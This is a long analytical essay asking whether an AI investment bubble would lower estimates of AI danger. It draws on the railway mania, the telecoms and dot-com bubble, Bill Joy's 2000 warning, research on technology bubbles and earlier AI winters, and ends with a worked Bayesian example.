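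Genuine warnings were easy to find, though. At the end of 1835 the London newspaper John Bull predicted that investors would lose their money, that respectable people would refuse to be "hurried along through the air", and that the noise would keep farm animals roaring all night. It said that if railways succeeded, they would "destroy all the relations which exist between man and man". John Bull therefore held both that railways were a bubble and that they were dangerous.

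Several fears turned out to be wrong. Passengers did not suffocate in tunnels. Landowners who expected their property values to collapse saw them rise. Opponents warned that Britain would run short of horses for hunting and the cavalry. Supporters also expected fewer horses, but welcomed the farmland this would free. Both were mistaken, because people still needed horses to reach the stations and railway companies needed them to move wagons.

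John Bull gave a better warning about monopoly. It objected to letting a company own a line and also control the trade on it, and Odlyzko notes that this concern eventually led to strict regulation in both Britain and the United States. The poet William Wordsworth protested that a line to Windermere would spoil the Lake District. The company built it anyway, and whether it spoiled the area is a matter of taste.

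Accidents were the clearest danger. On the day the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, a locomotive fatally injured William Huskisson, a member of Parliament and former cabinet minister. Rail travel was still far safer than stagecoach travel, as anyone who collected the statistics in the 1840s could see. But a train carried many more people than a coach, so a single mistake could kill dozens.

Parliament created a railway inspectorate in 1840, before the mania. Inspectors examined new lines and investigated accidents, but for decades they could do little more than advise companies to install better brakes and signals, and many companies objected to the cost. In June 1889 part of a crowded excursion train rolled backwards down a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and hit the train behind, killing about 80 people. Within three months Parliament passed a law that let the government require automatic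 brakes and signalling to keep two trains off the same stretch of line.

Share prices were not a measure of railway safety. The crash of the 1840s did not make trains safer, and the accident at Armagh happened some forty years later. An investor who concluded in 1850 that railways had been overrated, and that their brakes could therefore be ignored, would have made the same mistake found in the five-step argument.

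Britain made railways safer largely by waiting for accidents and learning from them. That can work when the worst accident kills 80 people, but it wouldn't work for the extinction that some people warn AI could cause, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

### Track and data centres

Although investors lost heavily, Odlyzko told Transformer that hardly any of the lines stood unused. Once a line has been built, its construction cost no longer affects whether it is worth running. The railway that earns £38,000 a year on £1.5 million is a terrible investment for the people who built it, but it still covers its running costs, so closing it would only increase their losses. A buyer who paid £400,000 for it would earn 9.5% a year.

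The same logic applies to data centres at first, but railways could last until demand caught up. Odlyzko estimates that revenue of about £30 million in 1850 would have left investors fairly happy, and the industry was still a little short of that in 1860. If AI chips stay useful for three years, a data centre would need new ones about three times during a ten-year wait for demand.

The buildings and power connections would last longer, but they probably wouldn't be as useful as a railway. Even after the rails wear out, the owner of a line still has an unbroken strip of land between two cities, which would be extremely hard to assemble again.

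Carlotta Perez of University College London, who studies how new technologies spread through economies, doubts that data centres are infrastructure. She told Transformer that railways, canals and the telegraph let every business reach more customers, while a data centre is like an expensive steel plant because it makes a product, which it relies on the existing internet to deliver. On this view, a surplus of data centres would make AI cheaper but, unlike the surplus of railways, would not open up new markets.

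Shane Greenstein makes a related but weaker point, that many AI data centres are too far from users to be good for much else. One of Transformer's readers pointed out that a signal can cross the United States and return in under a tenth of a second, while ChatGPT took about half a second to begin an answer. For most uses of a chatbot, nobody would notice the extra delay.

Comparing data centres with track also leaves out the AI models that data centres produce. Trained models don't wear out, so they and the methods for training them may outlast both the chips and the companies that bought them. That would be good for anyone who wants cheap AI, but any dangerous models would last too.

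## The dot-com and telecoms bubble

In the late 1990s investors overpaid for shares in internet companies and for the cable networks that were supposed to carry the internet's traffic. The dot-com failures are more famous, but the telecoms bubble is a better comparison for AI because telecoms companies built far more, digging up streets and laying cable under oceans. Andrew Odlyzko, who has studied both this boom and the railway mania, told Transformer that dot-com companies had giant valuations but made fairly minor investments. He said they built some warehouses, but nothing like today's data centres.

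The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record 5,048 on 10 March 2000. By 9 October 2002 it had fallen 78%, to 1,114, and it did not regain that peak until 2015.

The telecoms companies did even worse. Dreazen reported in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Wall Street Journal, 2002) that most long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy. They included Global Crossing, 360networks, XO Communications and WorldCom, and WorldCom had also admitted to more than $7.4 billion in accounting irregularities. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost over 95% of their value. The price of bandwidth fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, so capacity that had cost $100 ended up costing about $12. Odlyzko estimated the money spent on unnecessary networks at $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere, according to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003).

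Only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States was in use. This figure somewhat overstates the waste, because much of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench, so a company digging one has good reason to lay more strands than it needs. But more than a dozen companies had built expensive networks, often along similar routes, which was much harder to justify.

### How fast traffic was growing

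Almost everyone in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growing by a factor of about 12.5 every year. In October 1998, 17 months before the Nasdaq peaked, Coffman and Odlyzko of AT&T's research laboratories estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that traffic was only doubling each year.

Traffic grows 16-fold over four years on their estimate and about 25,000-fold on the industry's. Both paths in the table start from the traffic on American backbones (the main long-distance links) in December 1996. The table compares them with later estimates from *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001). All figures are in terabytes a month.

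| December | Estimated traffic | If it doubled every year | If it doubled every 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 6,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 12,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 24,000 | 37 million |

The last column is impossible. The United States had about 150 million internet users at the end of 2000, so 37 million terabytes a month would have been about 750,000 bits per second for each of them, day and night. Most users had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, did a similar calculation starting from 1994 and blamed the belief on "an astonishing degree of innumeracy".

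The belief had been true in 1995 and 1996. Traffic rose from about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996, or nearly tenfold each year, as web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought in the public. Growth then slowed to its earlier rate of doubling every year, but the industry kept using the figure from those two years. Railway investors had made a similar mistake when they relied on the success of the first lines.

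Dreazen traced the figure to UUNet, a WorldCom subsidiary that ran one of the largest backbones. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998) attributes the figure to UUNet in its second chapter but states it as fact in its introduction. Reed Hundt, a former head of the American telecoms regulator, wrote in a book that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. He later told Dreazen that the markets had believed the story "lock, stock and barrel".

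It is less clear whether UUNet misled people on purpose. People familiar with the company told Dreazen that it routinely counted capacity as traffic. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko (2010) wrote that UUNet's executives had mostly been talking about capacity, and only UUNet's own. If so, the error was partly a misunderstanding by journalists and investors. But in September 2000 UUNet's chief operating officer told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years, which is hard to read as a statement about capacity.

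Whether the networks were a good investment depended on how fast traffic grew. If 2.7% of the fibre is in use and traffic doubles every 100 days, the rest fills up in about 17 months. If traffic doubles every year, filling it takes a little over five years. Vint Cerf, an early internet architect who worked for WorldCom, told Dreazen that traffic growth might be as low as 40% in 2003, and at that rate the fibre would take almost 11 years to fill. Engineers were also learning to send more data down each strand, so it would have taken even longer. Few companies could keep paying interest on their loans for that long.

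Even with a perfect traffic forecast, investors could not have predicted how much money they would make. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that American mobile phones carried about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 2000, less than a tenth of the internet's traffic. Yet mobile companies took in about $49 billion that year, while internet access brought in less than $25 billion. People were willing to pay much more for a phone call than for the same amount of data on the web.

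Odlyzko called the internet's doubling every year unprecedented, since voice networks were growing by about 10% a year. Yet most of the companies that built the internet's long-distance networks went bankrupt, even though it was spreading faster than any earlier communications service.

### What enthusiasts and sceptics got wrong

The Commerce Department's report records what enthusiasts expected in 1998. It cites a forecast that a billion people might be online by 2005, which was about right. Its forecasts for online shopping ranged from $7 billion a year by 2000 to $115 billion within five to eight years. The $7 billion forecast was too low, since American shops sold $5.3 billion of goods online in the last three months of 1999 alone, according to a follow-up report, *Digital Economy 2000* (2000).

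Other forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change but expected it too early. InternetNews' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003* reports a prediction by the research firm Forrester that 6% of American consumer retail spending would be online by 2003. The share in late 1999 was 0.64%, so it would have had to grow by about 75% a year. It reached 6% in about 2014, although the official figures leave out travel, which Forrester had included. A shop that borrowed money because of Forrester's forecast could have gone bankrupt ten years before online spending reached that share.

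Several famous failures had sound ideas. Pets.com sold pet supplies online, Boo.com sold fashion and Webvan delivered groceries, and all three kinds of business are now ordinary. Webvan had tried to be first and grow quickly, whereas FreshDirect, a New York grocer, redesigned its supply chain to offer fresher food at lower cost and expanded slowly from a single site in Queens. FreshDirect had become profitable by about 2006, according to *Lessons of the Last Bubble* in strategy+business.

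Odlyzko thought the traffic myth had encouraged companies like Webvan to hurry. If the internet grows 16-fold every year, the first company into a market may become impossible to catch, so being first is worth almost any price. He believed that new products still took about a decade to spread widely, with the web and its browsers as the main exception.

People who doubted the internet itself did worse than the enthusiasts. The astronomer Clifford Stoll scoffed in Newsweek in 1995 at the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers online. Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet's growth would slow sharply and that by about 2005 its effect on the economy would look no greater than the fax machine's. Traffic growth had already slowed sharply, but that didn't make the internet unimportant. Odlyzko was a much better sceptic because he disputed one number and had measurements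 to support him.

Sceptical economists also pointed to weak returns from computers, as sceptics now do with AI. In 1998 the Commerce Department conceded that government data contained little direct evidence that computers had made most other industries more productive. American productivity growth had already picked up by then, and it stayed high until the mid-2000s. The lack of evidence was a poor guide to what computers could do, though it was a fair reason to doubt promises of quick profits.

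Much of the money went to people who hadn't paid for the networks. Investment bankers collected large fees for helping to finance them. A group led by Warren Buffett put $500 million into Level 3 after its collapse, and the company used the money to buy weaker rivals. Customers and later internet companies got cheap bandwidth. This fits Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep little of the benefit they create.

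### Privacy, crime and concentration

In the 1990s people's most common fears about the internet were credit card theft and misuse of their personal information. The fear of card theft faded quickly. The florist 1-800-FLOWERS told the Commerce Department that almost 75% of its customers had worried about it in 1996, but fewer than a third did by about 1998. Card fraud never went away, but it didn't stop people from shopping online. The worst damage from online crime later came from other kinds of attack, such as WannaCry, which locked computers in British hospitals in 2017.

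The warnings about privacy were more accurate. In one poll from the time, a majority of respondents said privacy was their main reason for not using the internet. The American government wanted companies to regulate themselves, and the Commerce Department expected targeted marketing to become commonplace if people came to believe that they could protect their privacy, but it became commonplace anyway. The crash may have contributed to this. Shoshana Zuboff argues in her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* that Google's founders disliked advertising until the crash made their investors impatient, and that the company then began using data about its users' behaviour to target advertisements. It is hard to know what Google would have done without a crash, but the fall in share prices did not protect people's privacy.

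Many futurists expected the internet to break up large companies, because cheap communication would let small ones deal with each other directly. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) pointed out that other forces were pushing companies into larger and larger mergers. They were right to doubt the futurists. In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and Google's parent and Amazon are now two of the biggest spenders on AI.

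### Bill Joy's warning of extinction

John Seely Brown was the chief scientist of Xerox and Paul Duguid was a researcher at Berkeley. They argued mainly against an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, which made many of the computers that ran the internet. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that new technologies could wipe out humanity. The essay appeared in the April issue of Wired, a magazine that had spent years celebrating technology. According to Markoff (2000), the issue went on sale on Monday 13 March, one trading day after the Nasdaq's peak.

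Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He wrote that a bomb explodes once, but a machine or organism that copies itself can quickly get out of control. He also thought small groups could use these technologies because, unlike nuclear weapons, they would "not require large facilities or rare raw materials." Companies were developing the technologies to sell, which made them harder to control than military research. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning people should agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies. Inspectors would check compliance, and scientists would follow a code of ethics.

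He thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule, was likely within 20 years. He expected that by 2030 intelligent robots would be possible and computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

The essay was connected to the bubble. Joy's worries began in the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at Telecosm, a conference run by George Gilder, one of the telecoms boom's best-known promoters. Joy and the telecoms investors both extended exponential curves far into the future. A reader in 2002 might reasonably have concluded that people in the technology business were bad at such forecasts and that Joy's deserved no more trust than UUNet's.

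But the evidence for the two curves was very different. Joy's forecast of a millionfold increase in computing power required about 20 doublings, or one every 18 months for 30 years. Computing power had already been doubling at that rate for about 30 years, and engineers had measured it. Nobody had good data showing that internet traffic was still doubling every 100 days. The collapse of the telecoms companies was a reason to check whether a forecast was based on measurements. Measurements supported Joy's forecast of computing power, but not his step from powerful computers to intelligent robots.

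The crash was nearly irrelevant to Joy's warning. Telecoms companies failed because they had borrowed too much and traffic grew more slowly than they expected. That would have happened whether or not self-replicating machines were possible, so the likelihood ratio was close to one. The crash did bear on part of his timetable, because he expected molecular electronics to become "enormously lucrative" within the decade and to draw investment into all of nanotechnology. Anyone who had relied on that should have moved Joy's date for assemblers later once investors no longer wanted to fund new technology.

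The early critics didn't argue from share prices either. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, because change frightens them. That is a reason to start with a low estimate of the risk, but it isn't specific to the technologies Joy feared. When Brown and Duguid replied on 13 April, the Nasdaq was already more than a quarter below its peak, and they didn't mention it. They argued that nanotechnology was still at the design stage, that robots couldn't learn significantly, and that computers were about as far as ever from the common sense of a five-year-old. They also said Joy had left out society's influence on technology. Protesters, regulators and treaties had greatly slowed nuclear power, and consumers were already resisting genetically modified food.

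Some of their technical objections have held up better than others. They thought useful nanotechnology was probably decades away, and 26 years later nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. They were also right about the robots of 2000. But they listed things machines would have to do before threatening society, including entering a debate and taking a class, and language models can now do a fair imitation of both. Joy's date of 2030 for intelligent machines looks much more reasonable in 2026 than it did after the crash. He was wrong about the facilities, at least for now, because the most advanced AI needs enormous data centres, which governments can find and inspect, although a finished model is easy to copy.

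People still argue about Joy's essay long after the crash. In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, Pethokoukis calls it a reminder of how confident people were that the technology boom would never end. He is an optimist about technology and thinks gloomy visions like Joy's hold back progress. Yet his evidence against Joy comes from the technologies themselves. He writes that nanomachines are still science fiction, gene editing seems more promising than scary, and AI has only recently become powerful enough to deserve a serious debate.

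Pethokoukis also suggests that fears like Joy's may have led the American government's nanotechnology programme, which began in 2000, to avoid research on assemblers. If so, the absence of assemblers is weaker evidence against Joy than it seems, because his warning helped to prevent what he feared. Brown and Duguid allowed for this in 2000, writing that a warning can turn out wrong because people act on it. Joy's warning probably explains only a small part of why there are no assemblers, since nobody had worked out in any detail how to get from computer simulations to a working one.

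## How often bubbles form around lasting or dangerous technologies

Railways and the internet are famous partly because they succeeded, so their bubbles are a biased sample. A fairer sample would also include bubbles around technologies that came to little, and important technologies that never had a bubble. Investors overpaying for AI would not by itself show that AI will matter enormously or that it is useless.

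### Which technologies attract bubbles

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland examine 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, including ones that didn't produce bubbles. They compare most earlier research to a study of racehorses that looks only at winners. If the winners ate a lot of oats, oats may seem to make horses fast, but the losers may have eaten just as many.

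They call any sharp rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust". They call it a bubble only if many inexperienced investors joined in and people were telling a persuasive story about the technology. In their account, four conditions make a bubble more likely:

1. Nobody knows how companies will make money from the technology, or which companies will.
2. Investors can buy "pure plays", meaning shares in companies that do little else.
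3. The technology makes a good story, so that many investors come to expect the same thing.
4. Inexperienced investors are entering the market.

None of these conditions concerns how well the technology works. Insulin saved children who would otherwise have died, yet Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in it, and no boom and bust in polyester or the laser. Broadcast radio met all four conditions. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether selling radio sets, making transmitters or running stations would make money, so investors could find a reason to buy almost anything. A share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932.

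Their most useful comparison is between electric arc lighting in Cleveland, Ohio, and in London. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with twelve arc lamps. A few wealthy local businessmen financed his company and mostly held on to their shares, which hardly anyone else could buy, and no bubble formed. In London, where small investors could trade shares easily and had two weeks to pay for them, companies selling the same system set off a mania in early 1882. Electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in five months, and then prices fell. Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a restrictive law, and London lagged behind Paris and New York in electric lighting well into the 1890s. The lamps were equally good in Cleveland and London, so the bubble was evidence about the London Stock Exchange rather than the technology.

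The link between the four conditions and bubbles is partly true by definition, because Goldfarb and Kirsch also include inexperienced investors and persuasive stories in their definition of a bubble. After settling on their framework, they tested it on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery. Still, some technologies that should have had bubbles according to the framework never did. Goldfarb has since given AI eight out of eight on their scale. That is a reason to expect a bubble, but the score would be the same if AI were far more or far less capable.

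Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2018), in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, tested 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles in the shares of the companies behind 73% of them. They use a looser definition of a bubble, which is any rapid rise in share price followed by a decline. Their method also leaves out innovations that investors couldn't bet on because no company behind them had traded shares, so the figure for all major innovations is probably lower. The bubbles were larger for more radical innovations, which counts against treating a bubble as a sign that a technology is weak.

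But both studies start from innovations judged major in hindsight. They can show how often important technologies have bubbles, whereas critics of AI need to know what share of technology bubbles form around important technologies. Sorescu and colleagues found about 37 bubbles. If there were also 37 bubbles around technologies since forgotten, half of all technology bubbles formed around something important. If there were 370 forgotten ones, the share is one in eleven. Nobody seems to have counted them, and doing so would be hard because companies that vanish quickly leave few records.

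### The bicycle boom

The British bicycle boom of the 1890s shows how badly investors can do in a bubble even when the product is excellent. Air-filled tyres, the diamond-shaped frame and better steel tubes had made bicycles comfortable and cheaper to produce. At the peak, British factories made about 750,000 bicycles a year, and 1.5 million of the country's 35 million people cycled.

In April 1896 promoters bought the Pneumatic Tyre Company for £3 million, ten times its nominal capital, and soon sold it to the public as the Dunlop company for £5 million. *Who Wins and Loses in a Bubble?* (Quinn and Turner, 2025) reports that an index of bicycle shares rose 184% between January and May. The index fell back, almost recovered by March 1897, and then lost 73% by the start of 1899. Of 141 actively traded companies, 113 no longer existed by 1910.

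The share registers of 25 of these companies show that directors and people who made or sold bicycles cut their holdings in time, while the number of shareholders who were wealthy gentlemen living near a stock exchange rose. The people who knew the industry best sold even though bicycles worked. If AI executives sell their shares, they may likewise know something about prices that has little to do with what their models can do.

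Quinn and Turner (2020), in *Wheeler-Dealers*, call this a useful bubble, but they thought the railway mania too wasteful to count as one. Several of the survivors moved into related industries, including Rover into cars and Triumph into motorcycles. Quinn and Turner compare a bubble to a fire, according to The Hustle's *What happens when the AI bubble pops?* In their explanation, a bubble needs cheap money, assets that are easy to trade and plenty of speculators, and a new technology often provides the spark. Other things can also provide it, as they did for the American housing bubble that burst before the 2008 financial crisis.

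### Perez's installation and deployment

Carlota Perez, the economist who doubts that data centres are infrastructure, thinks bubbles have a purpose. She divides the last 250 years into five technological revolutions, beginning with:

- the industrial revolution, in the 1770s
- steam and railways, in the 1830s
- steel, electricity and heavy engineering, in the 1870s
- oil, cars and mass production, in the 1910s
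- computers and telecommunications, in the 1970s.

Each begins with an "installation" period, when financiers pay for experiments, old industries decline and speculation becomes excessive. A crash follows. If governments then write suitable rules and spread the gains, a "deployment" period begins, when the technology reaches the whole economy and many people get richer. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she said in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025).

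The bubble matters in this account because a network is of little use until most of it exists. A railway between two villages won't attract many passengers, and early profits would never pay for a national system, but overexcited investors pay for it anyway. AI data centres don't fit this pattern. Perez told Transformer that she regards them as production capacity, and the network that delivers their output already exists. An AI bubble therefore wouldn't complete a network that ordinary investors couldn't finance, but this doesn't affect how powerful the models can become.

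Perez (2024) doesn't consider AI a new revolution. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, she compares it to plastics, which transformed many industries in the middle of the age of mass production but depended on the existing oil industry. AI similarly depends on microprocessors and the internet.

This makes her timetable hard to follow. Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, treated the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis as two stages of one event, the equivalent of 1929. In *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (Perez, 2012), she wrote that the collapse marked the swing from finance-led to production-led growth. Yet in 2025 The Irish Times placed AI in the "manic installation phase" of the same revolution. She can reply that governments never made the changes that deployment requires, and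 she has long argued that they must. But if a phase can last until governments act, the phases don't help much in predicting what follows an AI crash. Her sample also consists of five successes, so even if every golden age followed a crash, most crashes might not lead to a golden age.

### A boom and bust without foolish investors

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, of the University of Chicago, argue that prices can soar and collapse even if every investor is sensible. They have proposed two ways this can happen.

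Uncertainty about growth can produce what looks like a bubble even when investors price shares fairly. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) illustrates this with a share that pays $1 in the first year, when investors require a return of 10%. If they are certain that payments will grow by 5% a year, the share is worth 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $20. Now suppose there is an even chance of 1% growth and 9% growth. The average is still 5%, but the share is worth $11.11 in the bad case and $100 in the good one, so a sensible investor would pay the average of the two, $55.56. If growth turns out to be 1%, the price falls by 80%, which will look like a burst bubble even though $55.56 was a fair price given what anyone knew at the time.

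The other depends on risk. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) describes an economy that tries a new technology on a small scale, learns how productive it is, and then decides whether to adopt it everywhere. While the technology is small, its failure hurts only the people who invested in it, and they can protect themselves by owning many other shares. They might accept a return of 7%, so a share that will pay $5 next year, with payments growing by 5% a year, is worth $250.

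Suppose the technology does well and the whole economy starts to adopt it. If it disappoints now, almost everyone will be poorer at once, and owning a wide range of shares won't protect investors. They might therefore require a 10% return. Even if success has raised next year's payment to $6, the share is worth only 6 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $120, so the technology's success has cut the price by more than half.

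Investors can't profit from knowing this pattern, because they don't know in advance which technologies will spread. Many never do, and Pástor and Veronesi give the example of airships, which survive only on a small scale. Researchers looking back at the few technologies that transformed the economy find that share prices rose and fell each time, but investors who bought shares in all the candidates would have earned a fair return on average. If this is right, a fall in AI shares could be a sign that AI is succeeding, which would reverse the five-step argument.

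The theory about risk has not done well in later tests. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, ran the original code and found that prices collapse only if the decision whether to adopt the technology must be made on one preset date. Just before that date, a little good news can turn adoption from unlikely to almost certain, and the return investors require jumps. If companies can adopt the technology whenever they like, as they can in real life, the required return rises slowly over years. Good news about profits then outweighs that rise, and in the standard version of the model prices keep rising.

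Gutierrez and Ready also checked the theory against the dot-com crash. The theory requires share prices to fall while profits are still improving, but profits at the most highly valued internet-era companies fell along with their share prices. AI companies' profits and share prices rose together through the end of 2025, when the study's data end.

The autumn of 2026 seems to fit the theory a little better, since Nvidia lost almost half its value while reporting strong earnings. But in the theory, other companies' shares should fall too, because the whole economy has become riskier. On 24 November, AI shares fell while much of the market rose. Nvidia's 31% jump on the news about Huang was also unrelated to how widely companies were adopting AI.

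The bicycle boom provides another test, because cycle shares should have begun to move more closely with the rest of the market as bicycles spread. *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance* (Quinn, 2016) reports no significant change. It also reports that dividends grew much more slowly than share prices implied, even if investors had accepted an unreasonably low return. Quinn concludes that the evidence supports Perez, who thinks speculation pulls prices away from what companies can earn. His evidence on dividends is strong, but his test of risk is weaker because the British economy was never going to depend on bicycles.

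### Technologies that disappointed

In recent decades, several bubbles have formed around technologies that never met expectations. In early 2000 investors bid up shares in companies that made hydrogen fuel cells because they expected fuel cells to replace petrol engines. Shares in the Canadian manufacturer Ballard Power Systems lost more than 90% of their value over the next few years, and a quarter of a century later hardly any cars run on fuel cells. Shares in 3D Systems, which makes 3D printers, fell by a similar amount between early 2014 and early 2016. Many people had expected every home to have a 3D printer, but few do, although factories and laboratories use them. In cases like these, a critic who inferred from high share prices that the technology was overrated would have been right.

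AI has disappointed before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had fallen far short of what researchers had promised, and the government cut most of its funding for AI research. The American military also reduced its funding. People now call this slump the first "AI winter". There was no share bubble, because governments had been paying for nearly all the research.

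The second winter did involve investors. In the early 1980s companies began to sell expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules collected from human specialists. Other companies sold expensive specialized computers to run them. At a 1984 meeting of AI researchers, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank warned that enthusiasm was excessive and that another winter was coming. The market for the specialized computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same job for less. Symbolics, their best-known maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Expert systems themselves were costly to update and failed badly when a case didn't fit their rules.

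Critics in the 1980s were right about both the companies and expert systems. Anyone who had expected machines to match people by 1995 because of expert systems should have dropped that forecast. But the winter was much weaker evidence about AI in general. The method for training neural networks that most of today's AI relies on became popular in 1986, while investors were still paying for expert systems. ChatGPT came more than 35 years later. Both sides can use this history. If language models are a dead end, as McNamee suspects, a better approach may already exist, but it could need decades of work.

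The AI winters also differ from the fall in AI companies' shares in late 2026. By 1987 customers could see the limits of expert systems, but the models of 2026 were still improving quickly when the shares fell.

### Dangerous technologies that attracted speculators

Some economists defend bubbles by arguing that innovators keep too little of the benefit they create, so companies normally invest too little in new technology. *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth* (Morck, 2021) suggests that manias may make up the shortfall, even though the last investors to buy do badly. This defence assumes that the benefits to everyone else outweigh the harms. Speculators were drawn to aviation, uranium and genetic engineering, all of which could do great harm.

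In May 1927 Charles Lindbergh flew alone from New York to Paris. Goldfarb and Kirsch count 127 share offerings by airlines and aircraft companies in the wave that followed. Shares in Wright Aeronautical, which had built Lindbergh's engine, rose from $69 to $289 during 1928. In 1929 the company merged into Curtiss-Wright, whose shares fell from about $30 that year to less than $1 in 1932. American shares in general fell by almost 90%, so most of this loss was not specific to aviation.

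In November 1932, when aviation shares were still near their low, the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". He was partly wrong, because radar and fast fighters later stopped many bombers. British planners also feared 600,000 deaths in the first two months of a war, about ten times as many as bombing killed in Britain during the whole of the Second World War. But the danger was real. On one night in March 1945, American B-29 bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people. Boeing had designed the B-29 and Curtiss-Wright its engines. Both companies had been among investors' favourites in 1929, Boeing as part of a larger group called United Aircraft and Transport.

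Uranium shares boomed in Salt Lake City in 1954. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the only legal buyer, had guaranteed prices for uranium ore, and the geologist Charlie Steen had become rich from a mine he discovered in Utah. Promoters sold shares in new companies for as little as one cent, so a one-cent rise could double a buyer's money. Many of the companies owned only a claim to unexplored desert, and most of their shares became worthless. Professional investors made mistakes too, as when the investment company Atlas paid $9 million for a mine whose ore ran out much sooner than expected.

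On 1 March of the same year, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Fallout from the test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The American stockpile grew from about 1,700 warheads in 1954 to more than 31,000 in 1967, long after the penny shares had collapsed. Radon gas in badly ventilated mines also gave hundreds of uranium miners lung cancer.

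Even companies that found ore ran into trouble, because by the late 1950s the commission had more uranium than it needed and limited its purchases. Uranium had turned out to be plentiful, which hurt mining companies and made bombs easier to build. Cheap copies of AI models could similarly hurt AI companies and make dangerous uses of AI easier.

Genetic engineering followed a similar course, with less harm so far. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments because they feared creating dangerous organisms. In 1980 Genentech went public at $35 a share, and the price reached $88 the same day. Most biotechnology shares lost three quarters of their value between the mid-1980s and the end of the decade, according to a history by Burton Malkiel that Pástor and Veronesi quote. The disaster the biologists feared has not happened, but in 2001 Australian researchers reported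 that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus deadly even to many vaccinated mice. The earlier fall in biotechnology shares was not evidence that such a virus was impossible.

Other technologies did harm without any bubble. Freon, a coolant for refrigerators, attracted no speculative mania and helped to damage the ozone layer. Sorting a few examples by speculation and danger fills every box:

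| | Little danger | Serious danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share boom | Bicycles, broadcast radio | Aviation, uranium, genetic engineering |
| No share boom | Insulin, polyester | Freon, chemical weapons |

These examples show that a technology can be dangerous even if investors overpaid for it. They can't show how often overpriced technologies are dangerous, because aviation, uranium and genetic engineering were chosen for the harm they could do. In all three, the danger outlasted the fall in share prices. Even if the examples had been picked at random, this would be weak evidence of a general rule. If the danger outlasted the crash in only 37% of such cases, a random sample of three would still give this result about one time in twenty.

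The three booms are an even poorer guide to extinction. Only the uranium boom supplied material for a weapon that many people have seriously believed could end civilisation, and that weapon has not done so. History also can't include a technology that killed everyone, however likely that once was, because nobody would have survived to record it.

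## How far prices can tell us about danger

Bubbles form around technologies that transform the economy and around ones that disappoint. Proof that AI investment was a bubble should therefore lower someone's estimate of the danger only if bubbles are more common around technologies that disappoint than around ones that transform the economy.

### A worked example

The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be transformative. If it is, they put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. If it isn't, they put it at 1%, because people might still do terrible things with weaker systems. Their overall estimate is:

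(0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 1%) = 10.5%

They then learn for certain that AI is a bubble. They had considered this 60% likely if AI is transformative and 70% likely if it isn't. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, AI is transformative in 500, and 300 of those have a bubble. It isn't transformative in the other 500, and 350 of those have a bubble. AI is transformative in 300 of the 650 worlds with a bubble, or about 46%, so the person's estimate of the danger falls from 10.5% to about 9.8%.

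Likelihood ratios give the same answer faster. In this example a bubble is 60/70, or 0.86, times as probable if AI is transformative as if it isn't, so the odds that AI is transformative go from 1:1 to 0.86:1. A ratio of exactly one would leave the odds unchanged. Other inputs give quite different results:

| Chance of a bubble if AI is transformative | Chance of a bubble if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that AI is transformative, given a bubble | Danger, given a bubble |
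| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 70% | 0.86 | 46% | 9.8% |
| 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 25% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 58% | 12.1% |

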